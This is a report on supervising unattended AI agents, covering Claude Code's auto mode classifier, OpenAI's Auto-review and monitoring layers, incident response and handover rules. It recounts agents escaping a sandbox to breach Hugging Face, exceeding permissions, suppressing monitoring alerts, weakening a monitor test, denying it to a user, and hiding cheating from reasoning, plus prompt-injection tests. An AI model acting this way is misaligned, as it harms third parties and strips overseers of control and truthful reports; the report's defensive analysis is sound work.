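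A needless block usually does little damage, because the agent gets the refusal and tries another way. The bigger problem is the time someone must spend reviewing the refusals. The morning's list would contain about 408 actions, only eight of them harmful. At a minute each, reading the list would take almost seven hours.

A large number of blocks is weak evidence that the classifier is preventing harm. At Gusto, roughly 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked calls, all harmless, has a 10% chance of at least one block. To find out whether the blocks prevented harm, Gusto would have to look at what the classifier refused. One of its engineers, Chad Kunsman, said that the refusals he saw made sense because Claude had drifted from his request.

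### Real sessions and three blocked actions

In Anthropic's August comparison of flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). The model that graded the sessions scored the severity of any harm separately from how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which let Anthropic pick out harm the agent caused on its own initiative. There was a gap at every severity level Anthropic tested.

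The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often agents cause harm. They could also differ simply because the safety systems flag more sessions in one mode than in the other. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 10 of which involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions behind its figures, so readers can't rule this out. Because of this, and because users chose their own mode, the comparison is encouraging but far from conclusive.

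Anthropic also described three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier refused and asked the user what to do.
- During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, which are groups of programs running on shared computers. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of AI chips.
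- A user asked for read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role that would have given full administrative control of the cloud account.

The company could have prevented all three with fixed limits, by blocking the public site, restricting the agent to its own jobs, and stopping it from granting administrative roles. But somebody would have had to think of each limit beforehand, while a general rule against exceeding the user's request also covers cases that nobody listed. Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate the feature's benefits, so they show what the classifier can catch but not how reliably.

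### What has changed since March

The March error rates come from an older classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By September the default was Sonnet 5. Anthropic has also added the hard denies and more detailed rules about confidential information. Before the agent sends code to a server, the classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, since the same command can be routine or a leak depending on the destination.

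Some newer rules protect human supervision of the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier blocks an agent from approving its own pull request, merging one that no person has approved, or disabling a security test. It also blocks an agent from starting another agent without a sandbox or human approval, and from altering the record of its own session, which a reviewer needs in the morning to find out what happened.

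Other rules have become looser. In March, the classifier blocked agents from pushing code straight to a project's main branch, because this bypasses review. It now allows this by default but still checks the code's contents. A company that wants a person to review every change before it reaches the main branch should enforce this on the server that holds the code. A rule that requires a person's approval before each push is less reliable, because it matches the wording of the command and an agent can write the same command differently.

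Outside tests since March have mostly been favourable. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and Anthropic improved it in response. On a new set of attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this isn't an estimate of the miss rate in real work, because the attacks were deliberately malicious.

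In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even with the safeguards switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

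The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model, and attackers can adapt. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that worked 80% of the time, by Rehberger's count.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, but it is built around a sandbox. Codex can act freely inside the sandbox and has to ask before doing anything outside it, such as connecting to a blocked address or editing a file elsewhere. Auto-review sends these requests to a second agent instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes the reviewer but gives Codex no additional permissions.

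Trębacz and colleagues describe a sample of 720 requests, of which the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Unlike auto mode's classifier, the reviewer can read the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, as long as it doesn't change anything. For the "cancel my job" request, it could check whether the job belongs to the user. But it also reads more text that might contain planted instructions, and the agent's explanations might influence it.

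In tests on artificial cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and missed 9.7%. Auto mode missed 17%, but Anthropic tested it on real actions, which may have been harder to recognise than OpenAI's invented ones. Auto-review also refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories of attack. It refused 90.2% across all categories, including deletion and tampering, and Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the cases it allowed weren't very serious.

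In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access and no reviewer. Auto-review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. No attacks succeeded against Claude, but the underlying models differed so much that the comparison is weak evidence of which design is better. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

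Auto-review examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so the sandbox's boundary has to be in the right place. If a company puts its customer files inside, Codex can delete them without review. If the boundary is too tight, the reviewer gets many routine requests, and OpenAI advises companies to adjust the boundary rather than teach the reviewer to approve more. OpenAI also warns that the reviewer can make mistakes. During its own tests, people and AI systems misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused.

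### Restricting access or judging actions

Simon Willison thinks that companies should rely on restricted access instead of an AI system's judgement. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) objected that protection based on such judgement is non-deterministic, so the same action could get a different answer another time. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that predictably limits their access to files and network connections. After Anthropic published its August results, Willison asked for more independent confirmation and planned to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

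In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with malicious instructions. When Anthropic repeated the run 25 times, Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of them. Anthropic concluded that a check based on what the user wants can't be expected to catch this, because the instructions came from the user. A network limit or a sandbox without access to the credentials would have stopped it, whoever gave the instructions. Auto mode's hard deny on leaking data now covers such requests, but the classifier still has to recognise them.

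Anthropic agrees with much of Willison's argument. It advises companies to restrict the environment first, and describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. But its documentation calls a sandbox an additional defence and doesn't require one for auto mode, so a user who accepts the default settings may have only the classifier. Willison's order of priorities is safer for agents that run overnight, because a harmful action that the classifier misses can go unnoticed for hours, and a sandbox limits the damage.

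Restricting an agent's access can't entirely replace the classifier, because an agent has to be able to change something to be useful, and tighter limits mean it can finish fewer jobs. The classifier is most valuable for the access the agent still has, such as permission to delete branches on a server it shares with other people.

Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems, and some customers already do this. Kunsman leaves auto mode when a session involves Gusto's production systems and checks each tool call by hand. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the engineering manager Evan Magnussen has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

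Kunsman can do this because he works in short sessions during the day. An overnight agent that leaves such changes for the morning doesn't need credentials for the production system.

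## How are agents monitored, and how fast does someone respond?

A classifier judges one action at a time, and some harmful actions get past it. A monitor reads the whole record, so it can catch a problem that shows only across many steps, such as an agent that fails to log in, searches for a password and later enters a system not mentioned in its task. But a monitor usually reads the record after the agent has acted, so the harm it prevents depends on how soon an alert reaches someone who can stop the agent.

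OpenAI's monitor for its own agents is the best documented. The company has rebuilt much of it since the summer, after an incident involving agents it wasn't monitoring.

### One model reading every session

In March 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, to monitor 99.9% of its staff's work with coding agents. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It rated each case by severity, and the more serious ones went to a person for review within 30 minutes.

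SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because OpenAI's own testers were deliberately provoking the agents. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

A thousand alerts in five months is six or seven a day, few enough for a small team to read properly. If the monitor had flagged one session in a thousand, the team would have had tens of thousands of alerts to read.

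Few alerts can mean that agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed misbehaviour. OpenAI's main evidence against missed misbehaviour was that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported separately. But employees report only what they notice, so this comparison can't reveal misbehaviour that both they and the monitor missed.

The March system also reviewed sessions after they had finished. If an agent like Nuro's worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., the monitor would not start reading until 5 a.m. Even a review within 30 minutes of the session's end would come too late to stop something the agent did at 11 p.m.

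OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model trained for long tasks because it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions and gave users more control.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test its monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. Diario TI's *OpenAI* adds that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The 99.9% figure describes an earlier period, so the two don't conflict, but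 the later estimate suggests that companies should test their coverage regularly.

OpenAI first told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its working safeguards, then said that one fix was still under way. Neither group had verified the fixes. They had examined the system as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI expanded it.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

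The expansion followed the most serious incident so far, in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered most internal coding work and many large training runs but weren't running on these tests, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

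Staff and ordinary security tools did notice parts of what was happening. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates:

| 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it shouldn't have had | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp the importance of the message board |
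| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual scanning of the network, and responders traced it to a test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an internal software service had been compromised | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

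The alert on 27 June is the most instructive. The tool worked, and the responders correctly identified the test and the message board, but they decided the run could continue. Two weeks later, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. A better detector wouldn't have changed that decision, but a rule about which findings require stopping a run might have.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets (things like passwords and access keys) and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face had announced the attack on its systems three days earlier, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

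In August, OpenAI set new rules for responding to alerts. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune (2026). For the most severe alerts, responders then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work, even if they are unsure the alert is real. This reverses the assumption behind the June decision. Some harmless experiments will be paused, but the delay usually matters little if the work can restart later.

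### Four layers by October

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to far more of its work. That made cost and false alarms bigger problems, because having a powerful model investigate everything in depth would be expensive. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the solution OpenAI announced in August, in which cheap checks pass suspicious activity to more thorough ones. A post on 29 October gave the details, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* sets out its four layers:

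- Activation probes are small classifiers that check the model's internal activity, not its text, for worrying patterns. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, at the cost of false alarms.
- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests.
- An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's earlier history and run code in an isolated area to examine evidence.
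- For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the agent's record with network logs and other evidence from outside the conversation, then decides whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass, which lets it estimate how much misbehaviour the probes miss. Suppose the probes pass a million sessions and the reviewer reads 50,000 of them. If three of those turn out to contain real misbehaviour, the million probably contain about 60 such sessions. The estimate would still leave out any misbehaviour the reviewer missed.

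The reviewer checks internal Codex sessions without first running them through the probes. It does this at the end of each turn and whenever the software summarises a long history. OpenAI is also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would suit overnight work much better than a review at the end.

High-priority alerts at OpenAI usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically. But Diario TI reports that false alarms keep OpenAI from paging people around the clock for all work. Only alerts about its most advanced training runs can page someone at any hour. Alerts about other work page people during working hours, and paging for internal Codex use is switched off.

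OpenAI's internal use of Codex is the part of its work that most resembles an ordinary company's. If an employee leaves a coding agent running overnight, software will review the agent's actions but won't wake anyone with a page. OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause an agent's work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would be most useful overnight.

The October post doesn't give detection rates. OpenAI says monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two related models, but the company had written the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind. A company that switches its monitor to another model should therefore expect to revise the instructions and retest them.

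By November, OpenAI's monitoring covered every internal deployment that uses tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). METR, one of four outside organisations with access to OpenAI's systems, is to assess the monitoring again, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Detecting, reviewing and stopping

"Response time" can refer to three periods: from the agent's action to the alert, from the alert until someone starts reading it, and from then until the agent stops. A long delay in any one of them can make the overall response slow.

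On 20 September, during a training run at OpenAI, an agent that was supposed to have no access to the live internet found a way to reach it and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically. It didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

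Nearly nine-tenths of the total time therefore passed after someone had started looking at the problem. The accounts don't give the alert's severity level, but if it was one of the most severe, the run continued for about five times as long as the August rule allowed. The automatic stop may have added to the confusion, since a reviewer who expects software to end a run can reasonably assume the problem is minor if the run continues.

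Suppose an agent publishes 40 pages with wrong prices every hour. With the same delays as on 20 September, it would publish 10 before the alert, 2 more before anyone looked and another 100 before it stopped. Instant detection would prevent 10 of those pages, while stopping the agent within 30 minutes of the start of the review would prevent 80.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It also added two independent layers of network blocking. The direct harm was small, but OpenAI had assumed the model couldn't reach the internet in its written argument that the run was safe (its safety case).

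Detection can take much longer when an agent's actions affect somebody else's systems. On 18 June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and nobody found the breach until 11 August, 54 days later. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September. When detection takes weeks, reading the alert within three minutes rather than three hours makes little difference.

#### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

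OpenAI ran its expanded monitoring on the recorded activity of the agents that breached Hugging Face in July, to see whether it would have helped. In this test, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, Business Today reports. That was more than 30 hours before the breach. If staff had then taken as long to stop the agents as they did in September, they would still have finished more than a day before the breach.

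This is encouraging, but it was not a demanding test. OpenAI had studied the incident for weeks and used what it learned to improve at least some of its monitors, so the monitors were being tested on behaviour the company already knew about. The count also appears to start on 9 July, when an agent broke out of its sandbox, although according to OpenAI's technical report, agents had reached the internet the day before.

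A replay also can't show how people would have responded to the alert. On 27 June, responders who understood much of what was happening received an alert and let the test continue. The August rules should make that decision less likely, but staff still hesitated in September, after the rules had changed.

### When agents weakened the monitoring

In October, two of OpenAI's coding agents interfered with monitoring in code they were working on. Both were doing routine engineering work and neither was attacking anything, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

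On 3 October a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employee feedback from Slack into test tasks, and told it not to post anything in Slack. When the monitor in the researcher's system stalled, the agent first concluded that the ban on posting didn't cover automatic safety alerts. Its subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then reversed itself and had the subagent suppress the alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but they no longer reached a person. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

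Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying a feature from existing code. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. Astra loosened that requirement when it passed the job to a subagent, and both agents then treated the looser wording as permission to leave the monitor out. They also changed the test meant to guarantee monitoring. Astra reported the work as finished without mentioning the monitor, and when the user asked, it denied having removed the monitor.

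Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened. But neither case reached P0, the highest severity level and the only one that automatically stopped a run and immediately paged the security team. The published accounts don't give the number of hours detection took or the time anyone began a review.

A rating below P0 makes sense if severity measures the damage already done. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) notes that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected. But once the alerts are off, later misbehaviour may cause far more harm before anyone finds out. A company could reasonably treat any unapproved change to its monitoring as severe, even if nothing else has gone wrong.

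OpenAI is considering two explanations. The models may have put the assigned task first because they did not understand why monitoring matters, or they may have some tendency to evade monitoring in particular. The first explanation fits the way both agents applied an instruction about the task to the monitor as well, as an overeager agent might. It fits less well with Astra's false answer to a direct question, though models also make false statements about their work in other settings.

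OpenAI plans to tell the explanations apart by running pairs of comparable tests, having agents continue repeatedly from the same point, and examining the models' internal activity. The company says it doesn't "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior."

OpenAI requires Auto-review, an automated check on actions before they run, for all internal Codex use. It has specifically instructed the reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI also plans to define what monitoring each category of work needs and to end any work that doesn't meet those requirements.

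The second measure addresses a broader problem. OpenAI had seen several other cases in which an agent launched new work with monitoring turned off. The company was still monitoring the agent, but not the work it had launched. Checking whether each running job has a working monitor would catch these cases, whatever the reason monitoring was off.

### How much the reasoning reveals

OpenAI's monitors are useful partly because they read the agent's chain of thought. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked token and that this was arguably unauthorised. A monitor reading that wouldn't need to infer the agent's intentions from its commands.

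A model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Other research, including some by Anthropic, has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect why a model acted.

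Training can make this worse. If a model earns less reward whenever its reasoning reveals cheating, it may learn to keep cheating but leave it out of its reasoning, which OpenAI has seen happen. When a monitor flags an example during training, OpenAI therefore keeps the example and leaves the reward unchanged. But an agent may then still earn a reward for cheating if no other part of the grading penalises it.

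Companies that buy their agents may not see the full reasoning, so their monitors have to rely more on tool calls and on records from other systems, such as network logs. Those records also have the advantage of not depending on the agent's own account.

### What an ordinary company can copy

A company can't assume its AI supplier will notice a problem and call. OpenAI monitors some outside use of its most capable models, but it doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to its own reviewers. Where available, the system pauses the flagged conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent automatically to their security teams. Coverage depends on how a company connects to the model, and the monitor may have less context if the company has asked OpenAI not to retain its data.

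#### Logs

Monitoring an agent requires at least a log of every tool call, with the time, the command, the result and the name of the agent's own account. The log should be stored where the agent can't edit or delete it.

The company should also keep logs from the systems its agents use. If an agent reports that it updated 200 customer records but the database shows 2,000 changes, the difference should trigger an alert. OpenAI's last layer makes the same kind of comparison with far more data.

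#### Alerts

A small company can start with fixed rules, without an AI model. These rules might trigger an alert when an agent deletes more than 100 records in an hour, contacts an unfamiliar outside address, or opens a password file its task doesn't require. Changes to logging or alerts should also trigger an alert, and the rule that detects them should run somewhere the agent can't access.

The company also needs to know when its alerts have stopped working. After the agent silenced them on 3 October, the lack of messages could have looked like a night without problems. A harmless test alert every hour would help, because the on-call system could raise the alarm whenever one didn't arrive.

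An AI model can then read the records for problems that no rule describes. It should read them during the run, perhaps every 30 minutes, so that someone can still step in. False alarms limit what it can send to a person at night. If a company has 500 agent runs a night and the model wrongly flags 2% of them, the on-call engineer will get 10 needless calls and will probably stop taking alerts seriously. If a second, slower check clears nine of those 10 false alarms, the engineer will get only one needless call. Less urgent alerts can wait until morning.

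Tracking alerts over time is also useful. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks how often its monitors flag a model during training and uses the results in deciding whether to continue. When OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face incident, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the training runs that produced the model responsible. A company could count its alerts by type each week and investigate a steady rise, even if no single alert seemed serious.

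#### An on-call rota

Many companies already have engineers on call for outages, and the same people can often respond to alerts about agents. They need to know which alerts require stopping an agent immediately, and they need the authority to stop it. They also need written instructions for ending the agent's process, stopping any subagents and cancelling its credentials. If the credentials aren't cancelled, another program that has obtained them could continue to use them.

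If the first engineer doesn't answer within 10 minutes, the system can call a second. If nobody has answered after 20 or 30 minutes, it can pause the agent automatically. A needless pause loses a few hours of work if the agent is drafting web pages, but it could cause an outage if the agent keeps a payment service running. The second agent therefore needs a safe fallback, such as returning to the last working version and making no further changes until someone responds.

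Night-time shutdown drills should start by triggering an alert. A company can have an agent perform a harmless action that breaks a rule, then record when the alert fired, when an engineer opened it and when the agent stopped. OpenAI's response on 20 September would have looked excellent if judged only by the first two times. Companies can also test a new monitor by replaying logs of earlier mistakes through it, as long as some of those mistakes weren't used to design it.

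Companies should also specify in the rota who can restart an agent. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, after the compromised service had been rebuilt but before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. Agents were back on the internet the next day. An engineer who stops an agent at 3 a.m. can leave it off until someone has read the record and found out why it went wrong.

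## When does an agent hand over to a person, and when can supervision be relaxed?

Monitors and on-call engineers stop an agent from outside, but an agent or its harness can also pause partway through a task and ask a person to decide. A company has to choose in advance what triggers a handover and what should happen if everyone is asleep. Once it has seen enough of the agent's work, it can consider requiring fewer handovers.

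### What triggers a handover

The easiest triggers to define are actions that are hard or impossible to undo. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for judging whether a company's agents are ready for use, describes a hypothetical finance agent that is asked to pay a supplier $75,000. The requester is genuine and the company has paid this supplier before, but its policy requires an extra approval for payments above $50,000. Nobody has given that approval, so the software holds the payment.

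A fixed threshold can miss a payment split into smaller amounts, but a weekly limit on payments to each supplier would catch it. Someone also has to classify the actions correctly, because if the harness treats restarting a live server as an ordinary tool call, no threshold applies to it.

Unusual spending can reveal an agent that is stuck in a loop. An example configuration from Luo and Leon-Garcia limits a run to $1, three minutes and 40 calls to the model. But spending doesn't reliably indicate harm. The deletion at PocketOS took one request and nine seconds. An agent doing legitimate work, meanwhile, could exceed its budget on the busiest night of the year. A warning at 80% of the budget would give someone a chance to raise the limit before the work stops.

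Another common trigger for handing over to a person is a conflict between sources. In a Utah pilot where AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions, the system must escalate any case where the patient's identity or prescription doesn't match the records, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. This trigger fails when the agent finds only one of the two sources. It can also fail after the agent notices the conflict. In Xu and Wu's experiment with outdated instruction files, Claude Code reported the conflict in nearly every run but usually followed the file anyway. For facts that matter, such as a price or a bank account number, an ordinary program can compare the sources and stop the task if they differ.

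#### When a customer asks for a person

Patients in the psychiatric pilot can request human review at any point. Any company whose agents talk to customers could offer the same, and the model wouldn't have to judge when to hand over. But customers ask only if they suspect a problem. Jake Moffatt had no reason to question what Air Canada's chatbot told him about bereavement fares until the airline refused his refund.

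A scheduled follow-up can find some of the people who wouldn't have asked for help. Nolla Health, a company whose AI prescribes acne treatments in Utah, has patients check in every week. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that patients who aren't getting the results they want go to a clinician (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). He also said clinicians are available around the clock, which a company needs if it promises customers a person at 2 a.m.

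An agent that hands over few conversations may still be leaving customers without help. Suppose a shop's agent deals with 1,000 customers overnight and passes 50 to staff, a handover rate of 5%. Another 80 customers may have given up and phoned the next day, and the shop would have to count repeat contacts to find out. It should also count how often staff change the agent's proposed answer, because handovers that never change the answer take staff time without improving the service.

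### Can an agent tell when it is unsure?

Companies can also have an agent hand over to a person when its confidence score falls below a set minimum. Gartner's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight* recommends this, but gives no evidence that such scores identify the cases that need a person.

The main weakness of confidence scores is that a single error can make both the answer and the score wrong. For instance, an agent working from an outdated refund policy is likely to report high confidence in a wrong answer. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin flatly that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked.

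In Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, agents stopped to check with people more often as tasks became more complex. This is encouraging, but an agent could ask many questions on hard tasks and still fail to ask the ones that matter.

A company can test the scores on its own work. Suppose people grade 1,000 finished tasks and find that 18 of the 900 with high scores are wrong, as are 30 of the 100 with low scores. Low-scoring tasks are 15 times as likely to be wrong, so the score is useful. But handing over only those tasks would still let through 18 of the 48 mistakes. If most of the 18 came from one outdated policy, correcting the policy would help far more than raising the threshold.

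The company would have to repeat the test after changing the model, because a score of 80% from one model may mean something quite different from the same score from another. With the old threshold, the agent could hand the whole night's work to people, or almost none of it.

### Three blocks in a row

Claude Code's auto mode has a more precise trigger. In the design Anthropic published in March, it stops the agent and asks the user what to do after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If a script started the run and there is no screen for asking the user, Claude Code ends the process.

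Harmless work should rarely reach the higher limit. At the 0.4% false positive rate Anthropic measured, 1,000 harmless calls would produce about four blocks. Three blocks in a row are more likely, because an agent that needs a blocked action may try several versions of it. A person has to read the attempts to tell whether the agent was pushing towards something the user wouldn't allow or the classifier was wrong about a legitimate step.

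The limit matters because every retry is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. It missed 17% of overeager actions in Anthropic's test. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would have a 43% chance of getting one through within three attempts and 98% within 20. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that recognises one version of a command will probably recognise a similar one, but the calculation shows why a company would want to limit retries.

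The rule does not stop a harmful action that the classifier allows the first time. Also, if a scheduled run reaches the limit at 11:10 p.m., the process will end and the user will find most of the work undone in the morning.

### When nobody is awake

Auto mode waits for the user in one situation and ends the run in another. A company designing its own handovers has more choices:

| Response | Suitable example | Main risk |
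|---|---|---|
| Set the task aside and continue with others | A refund above the agent's limit | A deadline passes, or the queue becomes too long |
| Stop the whole run | Repeated blocks, or signs of a prompt injection | The rest of the night's work is lost |
| Take a safe default | A reply that promises an answer by noon | The default turns out to be harmful |
| Page someone on call | A failing service or a data leak in progress | Too many pages, or a tired engineer's mistake |

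In most office work, an agent can set a task aside and continue with others, as long as the problem affects only that task. If it finds two conflicting price lists, it shouldn't continue with other pages that depend on them.

Sure's framework lists several kinds of safe failure. The software can refuse an action until its conditions are met, pass it to a person, carry out only the permitted part, or isolate a doubtful source. It can also prepare the action without letting it take effect. In the $75,000 example, the agent fills in the payment overnight, but the software records which approval is missing and sends nothing to the bank. When finance approves the payment in the morning, the software checks the same request again before releasing the money, because the supplier's bank details or the policy may have changed.

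In another of Sure's cases, a manager asks an agent about an employee's leave. The agent finds an outdated policy page and has a stored note about an exception for somebody else, but the rule where this employee works is stricter. The software isolates the old page, limits the reply to approved wording and passes the exception request to a person. The manager gets a partial answer at night and the rest the next day. These cases are illustrations, and Sure doesn't report measurements from a working company.

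Doing nothing can be unsafe, since a failed server stays down until someone acts. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, by an executive at the networking company Extreme Networks, describes two imaginary agents that repair a network at night without notifying anyone. One checks its repair against set limits and leaves a full summary for the morning. The other makes three further changes that are broader than intended, but its rules don't require it to flag them, so the morning reviewer assumes that all is well. Extreme Networks benefits if companies buy such agents instead of building their own, but the example is a fair warning that an agent may raise no alerts because its rules for raising them are incomplete.

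Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype can pause either at points fixed in advance or when an agent requests a review. They ran three sample applications 50 times each, with a script that approved every request automatically. The runs therefore show that software can pause for a decision, but not how long people take to decide or how good their decisions are.

### 240 cases by morning

When agents set tasks aside overnight for a person to review, that work moves to the next day. Suppose a company's agents handle 12,000 tasks a night and escalate 2% of them. Reviewing those 240 cases at six minutes each takes 24 hours of work. Three people could clear them in an eight-hour day if they did nothing else and took no breaks.

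Three reviewers would still fall behind, because the agents also work at weekends. Seven nights produce 1,680 cases, which take 168 hours to review, while three people working 40 hours each can review 1,200. The company would need five reviewers to keep up. With three, the backlog would grow by 480 cases a week.

A single reviewer would have only two minutes per case and would end up approving cases by habit, as people do with permission prompts. Gartner recommends writing this work into managers' job descriptions and giving them time for it.

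The company can reduce the reviewers' work without hiding problems. If 60 of the 240 cases come from the same conflict between two price lists, someone can settle the conflict once and let the agents finish all 60. Each handover should include the original request, the sources, the agent's proposed action and the deadline, so that the reviewer doesn't spend four of the six minutes looking for them. Reviewers should handle cases due at noon before those that can wait until Friday.

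Raising the threshold for escalation also shortens the queue. At 1%, only 120 cases would wait in the morning, but the agents would have settled the other 120 alone. Someone should check a sample of those before the company concludes they were safe to release.

### Relaxing supervision in stages

An agent that keeps proposing the right action may eventually need less checking. Under graduated autonomy, a company supervises the agent closely at first and relaxes supervision as the agent proves reliable. How much the company relaxes it should depend on the risk of each action and whether anyone can reverse it.

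Sure divides this into five levels:

- At level 0, the agent works only in a sandbox.
- At level 1, it can find and summarise information.
- At level 2, it can prepare actions for a person to approve.
- At level 3, it can take a limited set of actions itself.
- At level 4, it can complete whole approved workflows under continuous monitoring.

Sure thinks most companies should begin at level 1 or 2.

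Nolla Health's pilot is a detailed public example of these stages. It began on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI app issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne, which normally requires a licensed clinician. The app can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the stages:

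| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to the 500th | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect |

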